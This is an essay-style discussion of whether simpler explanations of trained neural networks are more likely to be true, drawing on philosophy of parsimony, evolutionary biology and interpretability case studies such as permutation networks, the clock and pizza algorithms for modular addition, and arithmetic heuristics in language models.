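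For example, a teacher finds the same misspelling in two essays and wonders whether one student copied from the other. If 1% of essays contain the misspelling, the probability that both essays contain it is one in 10,000 if they were written independently and one in 100 if one was copied. The match therefore favours copying by 100 to 1. If 90% of essays contain the misspelling, the probabilities are 81% and 90%, so the match is almost no evidence of copying. A single source is simpler than two in both cases, but the strength of the evidence for it depends on how common the misspelling is.

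Sober has argued since the 1980s that this holds generally, and that an appeal to parsimony is only as good as the background assumptions about its subject. The four-step argument relies on assumptions of this kind. Equally faithful explanations make the test results equally probable, so those assumptions must concern the explanations' prior probabilities, and they come from what we know about training.

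### A prior that experiments can measure

We can't test a prior over the laws of nature by counting how often simple laws occur, because we have only one universe, don't know what process (if any) selected its laws, and can't run that process again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* quotes a group of earth scientists who complain that there is little empirical evidence that the world is simple, and who trace scientists' commitment to simplicity largely to seventeenth-century theology.

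The process that produces a network is a program somebody wrote, so researchers can rerun it from other random weights, change one setting at a time, and see which mechanisms result. When He and colleagues did something like this with 30 recurrent networks, their counts gave odds of about two to one for circuits of three units over circuits of two. Such counts also help with what Sober (1998), in *Simplicity in Scientific Theories*, calls the weighting problem, which is how much simplicity should matter compared with other considerations. Scientists usually answer this by judgement, but odds of two to one are easy to weigh against other evidence.

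Kelly's charge that a prior favouring simplicity begs the question doesn't apply to a prior based on counts from previous training runs. Such a prior assumes only that the next run will resemble the previous ones, and every experiment makes a similar assumption.

Counting mechanisms can reintroduce the circularity, though. Researchers must first identify the mechanism in each network, and if they look for the smallest circuit that works, they will find small circuits whatever training favours. He et al. counted the units in the smallest sufficient set in each network, so their numbers don't show how much the networks also used other units. Networks small enough for researchers to test every candidate explanation would provide better evidence. Some comparisons, such as Kumar et al.'s count of distinct internal patterns in the two skull networks, also don't require choosing an explanation.

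Cost is another limit. Anyone with a laptop can train a small network 30 times, but hardly anybody could afford to do that with a leading language model, so a prior for the largest models has to be extrapolated from smaller ones.

The argument from training is a claim about particular networks, so it can be false, and it has already failed for some. The simplicity bias weakened in tanh networks with large initial weights, and a network trained by gradient descent to produce an image of a symmetrical skull learned an irregular mechanism for doing so.

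Freeborn borrows the term "monstrous" from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who applies it to theories made of unconnected claims, where evidence for one claim doesn't support the others. Scientists have good reasons to avoid monstrous theories. But if a network handles each region of its inputs separately, the true explanation of that network is monstrous, and an elegant, unified one is false. Testing the unified explanation in one region would also provide little evidence about whether it holds in another.

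### Evolution as a parallel

Biology is the closest parallel in science, because biologists know a lot about the process that produced the things they study. The biologist Francis Crick thought the razor useful in physics but "a very dangerous implement in biology" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Crick had experience of the danger. In the 1950s, biologists knew that DNA has four letters and that proteins contain 20 standard kinds of amino acid. If three letters specify an amino acid, there are 64 possible triplets, which seems far too many. In 1957 Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel suggested that only some triplets have a meaning, chosen so that a cell can never misread a message by starting at the wrong letter:

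- A triplet such as AAA can't have a meaning, because AAAAAA would look the same from several starting points. This rules out four triplets and leaves 60.
- The other 60 form 20 groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. The message ACGACG contains all three, so at most one triplet in each group can have a meaning.

The maximum is therefore 20, exactly the number of amino acids. The theory was elegant, but Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei showed in 1961 that it was wrong. They found that a message made of a single repeated letter produces a chain of one repeated amino acid, which the theory had ruled out. In the real code, 61 of the 64 triplets stand for amino acids, and some amino acids have six triplets.

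In his 1977 essay *Evolution and Tinkering*, the biologist François Jacob gave a general reason to expect untidy mechanisms. He argued that evolution works more like a tinkerer, who makes something useful out of whatever is lying around, than like an engineer, who works from a plan and orders suitable parts. His examples include the lung, which began as a pouch in the gullet of certain fish. The low-hanging fruit prior describes training in much the same way, as a process that keeps whatever already works and builds on it.

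*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022) offers evidence on the other side. Johnston and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the one behind the early work on the parameter-function map, applied similar reasoning to genes. Many gene sequences can produce the same structure, and simple structures need less specific instructions, so random mutations should produce simple structures far more often. The researchers found this bias in protein clusters, RNA folding patterns and a model of a gene network. They argue that the bias helps explain why symmetry is so common in living things, even where it offers no obvious advantage.

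Jacob's account is compatible with that of Johnston and colleagues. Johnston and colleagues compare how often random changes to the genes produce each structure, much as random weights produce some functions more often than others. Jacob describes how a long series of such changes, each of which had to work at the time, builds an organ. The analogy with networks is loose, since the shape of a protein cluster isn't a function that gives an output for every input. To the extent that it holds, it supports step 1 and counts against step 2, because a process can favour simple products and still assemble them into complicated mechanisms.

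Biologists understand how evolution works but still have to dissect organisms. Their understanding helps them decide what to look for, such as structures left over from an earlier use, and knowledge of training can help interpretability researchers in the same way. Interpretability researchers can also repeat the whole training process, whereas biologists can rerun only short stretches of evolution in the laboratory.

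### The network's razor and the investigator's

When Mingard and colleagues asked whether networks have an "inbuilt Occam's razor", they meant the simplicity bias of step 1, which affects how a network fits its training data. Step 4 recommends a different razor, for an investigator choosing among explanations of the network. The first razor doesn't by itself justify the second, because a network that favors simple fits to its data need not work in a simple way, just as a physicist who always prefers the simplest theory need not have a simple brain.

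The two razors also succeed under different conditions. The network's razor works if its data follow the kind of pattern that training favours. Sterkenburg stresses that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, which help in some circumstances and hurt in others. He illustrates the limits of prediction with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can compute a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. A trained network is computable, so there are simple rules that it will get wrong for ever. The investigator's razor depends only on whether networks are simple inside and whether our descriptions fit them, not on whether the world is simple.

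Networks from earlier experiments show that either razor can work without the other:

| Network | A short explanation | Does the network do its task properly? | Is the explanation true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, after grokking | It combines a few trigonometric frequencies | Yes | Yes |
| Modular addition, while still memorising | It adds the numbers and takes the remainder | No, it fails on new pairs | No |
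| Photographs with telltale boxes | It looks for the box | No, it often fails when the box moves | Largely |
| Skull | It draws one half and mirrors it | Yes | No |

In the photograph example, the bias toward easy cues made the network unreliable, but the same bias would have led a researcher to the right explanation.

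## How simpler explanations have fared when checked

Few disputes over how a trained network works are well documented, and most of those concern small networks that do some form of arithmetic. The researchers argued from evidence, not simplicity, but we can ask in hindsight which explanation a preference for simplicity would have picked and whether it held up.

### Combining permutations

A permutation is a way of rearranging a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always gives a third. Mathematicians call a system like this a *group*, and addition with remainders is another example. Two teams studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to compute the third permutation from the first two.

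Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices, which are square grids of numbers. A *representation* assigns a matrix to every permutation, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices for the two inputs.
2. It multiplies them.
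3. For each possible answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes that answer, then adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, the *trace*, is largest for the right answer.

The main network seemed to use two representations. One assigns each permutation a single number that shows whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the other, the standard representation, assigns it a 4 × 4 matrix. The traces from these two explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and discarding everything else in the outputs reduced the loss by 70%.

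Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no sign that it multiplied any matrices except 1×1 ones. In their explanation, the network uses *cosets*, sets such as "all permutations that move object 1 to place 5". A typical neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation to one that depends on the second. Each number takes one of five values between −4 and 4, and the two sum to zero if and only if the combined permutation is in the neuron's coset. A neuron that fires therefore rules out its coset, and 25 facts of the form "object 1 is (or isn't) in place 5" identify the permutation.

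Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation on 128 networks. Removing every neuron without a coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. Swapping the embedding tables for the first and second input reduced accuracy to 1%, as expected. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value function lowered the loss, which should happen if all that matters is whether the two numbers entering a neuron cancel.

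For the standard representation, the coset and trace explanations predict the same outputs up to a constant, so the network's outputs couldn't settle the dispute. In the coset explanation, the network in effect counts how many objects a candidate answer puts in the same place as the correct one. The correct answer scores 5, and an answer with two objects swapped scores 3. The trace is always one less than this count, giving 4 and 2, so the 84.8% supports both explanations equally.

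Which explanation is simpler depends on what we count. The matrix explanation is simpler as a theory because its three steps work for any finite group, with the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition as a special case. The coset explanation requires less computation, since multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, whereas a coset neuron adds two numbers and checks the sign.

### A test by proof

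Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons fit together. The matrices of a representation can shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. For the standard representation, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. A complete circuit has one neuron, or a group of neurons that act as one, for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. The weights from an input to a neuron fit this pattern if and only if they fit both earlier descriptions.

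To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects and wrote compact proofs, which use an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than trying every input. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for all 100 networks. The matrix explanation treats the ReLU step as a black box, and they could not get an informative guarantee from it either. Their own explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average and took about a third as long as trying every input. This guarantee was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for most of the others. It averaged 91.7% for the 55 networks in which they found no departure from the explanation on inspection.

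A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof takes judgement, and Wu and colleagues say that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. Their other check is more worrying. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset explanation cannot be true and got results in the same direction, so those interventions would have supported a false explanation too.

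A preference for simplicity would have favored one of the two 2023 explanations, depending on how simplicity is measured, but both turned out to be incomplete. The most successful explanation combines them and is longer than either. *Sequential Group Composition*, a 2026 paper on a longer version of the task, credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two approaches.

Simplicity did better on the narrower question of which representations networks learn. Permutations of five objects have two representations with 4 × 4 matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard one much more often, which the size of the matrices can't explain. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Across all the representations, the networks' preferences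 follow the size of this set, not the size of the matrices.

Training seems to favour the smaller circuit here, if we measure size in neurons. But Wu and colleagues found the pattern in frequencies that were already published, so it explains known results and is not yet a successful prediction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem the general question of how likely a network is to learn each representation, given its width and the strength of its weight decay.

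### The clock and the pizza

The second dispute is about modular addition. In the trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described, the network places both numbers on a circle and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the "clock" and describe an alternative, the "pizza", in which the network takes the midpoint between the numbers' positions on the circle.

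On a twelve-hour clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 to 8. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find a pair's sum from the line its midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. For example, 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. A network can avoid this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another.

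The two algorithms predict slightly different outputs. For inputs a and b, a candidate answer c and a circle whose angle per step is w, the scores are:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so a pizza network should be less confident when a and b are far apart on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to treat both inputs alike, which leaves it without an easy way to multiply them. When they isolated each of the three main circles in turn in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs, and the clock formula about 75%.

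Without the pizza formula for comparison, the clock formula's 75% might have looked like decent support for it. By a rough calculation, the clock formula would explain about 80% of the variation even in a network that followed the pizza formula exactly, because the two formulas differ by only one factor. So an explanation can score well just because it resembles the true one, and researchers can't tell that this has happened until someone thinks of the other explanation.

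The network with ordinary attention appeared to use the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in the correct answer's score remains among input pairs that are the same distance apart. A low value means the score depends mostly on distance, as it does in the pizza algorithm. The value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. When they increased the strength of attention from the fixed setting to the ordinary one, networks switched from pizza to clock at a fairly definite point, which came at a higher strength in wider networks.

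The clock algorithm has the shorter formula and is familiar to anyone who can read a clock. But the pizza algorithm is easier for a network without attention, because it uses absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, and needs no multiplication. A researcher would have identified that network's algorithm correctly by asking which one its parts could compute most easily, but not by preferring the shorter formula.

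### Later doubts about the clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claim that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They use a simple model of the first layer, in which each neuron adds a wave that depends on *a* to one that depends on *b*. They prove that, in this simple model, if training treats the two inputs symmetrically, the combined activity of the neurons that share a frequency must form either a disc, as in the pizza, or a torus (the surface of a doughnut), rather than the circle that a clock would form.

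They then downloaded the two networks Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two directions captured more than 99% of the variation in the relevant neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc. Both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as the distinguishing sign of a pizza.

This is good evidence that the two networks begin their computation in the same way, but weaker evidence that they run the same algorithm throughout, because the theorem covers only the first layer of neurons and Zhong and colleagues' measure of the outputs clearly distinguished the two networks. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, neither network runs the algorithm with the shorter formula.

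Nanda and colleagues modelled neurons with formulas that included products of waves. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that simpler formulas, using only sums of waves, fit the first layer very well. In networks without attention, they could replace every neuron in every layer with such sums and keep 100% accuracy. Deeper layers of transformers still needed the products.

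### One account for both

McCracken and colleagues also propose a single account of the clock, the pizza and networks without attention. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

The researchers report that they first expected a network adding modulo a composite number to use the Chinese remainder theorem exactly. With a modulus of 66, for example, it would work with remainders that fit the factors 2, 3 and 11. Early results seemed to support this, because networks preferred frequencies that fit the factors. But they often learned only one such frequency along with several that didn't fit, and neurons using either kind behaved alike. A looser version of the theorem described the networks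 better than the exact one, much as the real genetic code turned out to be less tidy than the one Crick had proposed.

In the looser version, a neuron responds to a stretch of neighbouring positions on its circle instead of one exact remainder. A single frequency leaves many candidates for the answer, and a few frequencies together leave one. The number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. If n is the modulus and a network picks m frequencies at random, McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, whenever

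m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

With ρ at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 and eight for a modulus of 10,000. Nanda and colleagues found three to eight frequencies in their networks.

The evidence for this account covers networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and both prime and composite moduli. But the account fits this range partly because it is less specific. McCracken and colleagues compare it to an abstract algorithm that programmers can implement in different ways, and they count the clock and the pizza as two implementations. An account that allows for both is more likely to be true than one that specifies either, but it can't be used to determine which one a given network uses.

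McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that cosets, exact or approximate, will explain networks trained on every finite group. For permutations, the conjecture relies on Stander and colleagues' explanation, but Wu and colleagues could not use that explanation to prove any minimum accuracy. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied the groups between simple addition and permutations. Their team also overlaps heavily with Moisescu-Pareja's, so the two 2025 papers don't independently support each other.

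### Arithmetic in language models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models add using a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each respond to some pattern in the problem. The natural guess would have been that they learn an algorithm like the one taught at school.

One neuron the paper describes responds to results between 4 and 6 and to results that match the pattern "005". The number tokens it promotes most strongly include "5", "05" and "005", but also "948" and "324", which fit neither description, so even the label for a single neuron is incomplete.

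Rules like these can combine to give exact answers. Suppose some neurons favour results from 340 to 349 and others favour results that end in 4. Neither group can add, but together they pick out 344. This resembles McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, where several frequencies each narrow down the answer.

"One algorithm" and "many heuristics" may differ less in how the network reaches an answer than in how long the description is. In modular addition, a single formula describes nearly all the first-layer neurons once we fill in a frequency and two offsets for each. If the heuristics in a language model follow no common formula, an explanation has to list them one by one. The school algorithm is much shorter than such a list, so a preference for short explanations would have favoured it.

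Simpler explanations seem to be partly right for small transformers trained only on addition. According to *Clustering and Alignment*, Quirke and Barez (2024) found that these networks split the task into separate streams for each digit, as people do on paper, but use different algorithms for different digit positions.

These findings describe models from 2024 and earlier. Later models may use a general method in place of some of these heuristics. The theory of circuit efficiency suggests they would if they saw enough varied sums in training. More accurate answers wouldn't show that a model had made this change, because a large enough collection of heuristics can also be accurate.

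### Short to state or cheap to run

In several of these cases, the explanation that is shorter for a reader is not the one that is cheaper for the network.

| Question | Shorter to state | Cheaper for the network | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations: matrices or cosets? | Matrices | Cosets | A combination |
| Permutations: which 4 × 4 representation do networks learn more often? | Tie | Standard | Standard |
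| Addition without attention: clock or pizza? | Clock | Pizza | Pizza |
| Addition with attention: clock or pizza? | Clock | Unclear | Disputed |
| First-layer neurons: sums or products of waves? | Sums | Sums | Sums |
| Composite moduli: exact or approximate remainders? | Exact | Unclear | Approximate |
| Language models: one algorithm or many heuristics? | One algorithm | Unclear | Many heuristics |

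The explanation that was shorter to state held up in one case. In four cases we can tell which explanation describes a mechanism that is simpler for the network to implement, and that explanation held up in three of them and was partly right in the fourth. We would expect this if training favours mechanisms that are simple for the network to implement, and if these often differ from the ones that are simple for us to describe.

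However, nobody specified a measure of complexity before the results were known, and it is easy to find one afterwards that fits. Seven questions is also a very small sample, especially as six of them concern permutations and modular addition. The table leaves out comparisons in which one explanation is far longer than the other, where the simpler explanation has been right more often. For example, after grokking, Nanda and colleagues' network used a few frequencies rather than a table of thousands of answers.

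### Which explanations get published

Published explanations cover a biased sample of networks, because researchers can only publish the explanations they find, and simple mechanisms are easier to find. Suppose 20% of networks have a simple mechanism, and researchers explain half of those but only 2% of the others. Out of 1,000 networks, they would explain 100 simple ones and 16 complicated ones. About 86% of the published explanations would then describe simple mechanisms, which only 20% of networks have.

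The work on these small networks shows several ways in which this happens:

- *Choice of task.* Researchers picked modular addition and permutations partly because mathematicians already understand them thoroughly. Stander and colleagues say that work on toy networks has succeeded largely because the networks' circuits reflected the true structure of the task.
- *Choice of network.* Stander and colleagues analysed only networks that had fully grokked, because such networks have often formed "clean generalizing circuits".
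- *Choice of what to analyse.* The contest between clock and pizza covers only networks that arrange the numbers in circles. By Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, 34% of their successful one-layer transformers did so, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left a detailed analysis for later.

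The figures for circles are the most telling because they show how many networks fit neither the clock nor the pizza explanation. All of these networks reached 100% accuracy on new examples. Someone who read only about those two explanations could easily conclude that transformers generally solve modular addition in one of these ways.

Selection may also make simple explanations look worse in the table above than they are, even though the wider literature makes simple mechanisms look more common than they are. Researchers tend to re-examine an explanation when they suspect it is wrong, and a surprising correction is easier to publish than a confirmation. Because the table lists disputes, it leaves out simple explanations that nobody has challenged.

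### When nobody finds any structure

Failing to find structure in a network doesn't show that there is none. For example, two teams examined the permutation networks closely, and both missed the sets of vectors that Wu and colleagues later found. The pizza algorithm also went unnoticed until Zhong and colleagues looked for it. Some of the networks with lines and curves may have equally neat, undiscovered explanations.

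But a failed search is still some evidence against a simple mechanism, and better searches provide stronger evidence. In the example above, researchers fail on half of the simple networks and 98% of the complicated ones, so a failure lowers the probability that the network has a simple mechanism from 20% to about 11%. Suppose instead that the network is very large, and researchers would find a simple mechanism only 5% of the time and a complicated one almost never. A failure then lowers the probability only from 20% to about 19%. Failed searches are therefore much weaker evidence about large networks than about small ones.

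A failure to explain a network is more informative when independent evidence also suggests that the network is disordered. Among the networks that Wu and colleagues could not explain, one group had a higher loss and larger weights than the networks they could explain. This suggests that training had settled on a worse solution, and that the search for an explanation failed at least as much because of the networks as because of how the search was done. A second group used only some of the expected pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks were approximating the full sum, which would be a kind of structure their explanation didn't cover.

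### What a fair test would require

We can test a preference for simpler explanations on networks whose mechanisms we already know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two sets of evaluations on synthetic tasks from 2024, one by Gupta and colleagues and one by Thurnherr and Scheurer.

Researchers can check whether a method recovers the truth by testing it on networks whose mechanisms they already know. These tests are less useful for deciding whether shorter explanations of trained networks are more likely to be true, because when engineers choose the mechanisms, they determine how often those mechanisms are simple, rather than gradient descent. Networks trained in the ordinary way avoid this problem, but nobody knows their mechanisms in advance.

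One way out is to use networks small enough for an exhaustive search, like the ones that Méloux and colleagues trained on XOR. Another is to let new evidence decide. A test of the second kind could work as follows:

1. Choose the tasks and training settings, train the networks, and include every one of them, even those that look hopeless.
2. Have separate teams explain each network, and keep the pairs of conflicting explanations that pass the same tests of faithfulness.
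3. Measure the length of each explanation in description languages fixed beforehand.
4. Compare the explanations' predictions on interventions that neither team has seen, with judges who don't know the lengths.
5. Count how often the shorter explanation wins.

If the shorter explanation is better 60% of the time, the test would need about 200 pairs of explanations to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from chance. If it is better 80% of the time, about 20 pairs would be enough, but there are too few well-documented disputes to reach even that number.

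The test should include some networks for which a given explanation is known to be false, because a test that a false explanation also passes cannot distinguish between rival explanations. Wu and colleagues' check on the coset interventions illustrates this.

A test should also vary the strength of the networks' simplicity bias. Shorter explanations might beat longer ones for reasons unrelated to training, for example because people make more mistakes in long explanations. If training is the reason, shorter explanations should win more often for networks with a strong bias than for networks with a weak one, such as Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks with large initial weights.

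Wu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this design. They trained 100 networks from random starting weights, applied the same standard to a rival explanation and their own, and reported the networks on which their own failed. But the comparison was not blind, because they wrote the proofs for both explanations. The proofs also measure how much computing time an explanation saves, not its length. Testing the preference for shorter explanations would require adding a measure of length and having people with no stake in the result write the proofs.
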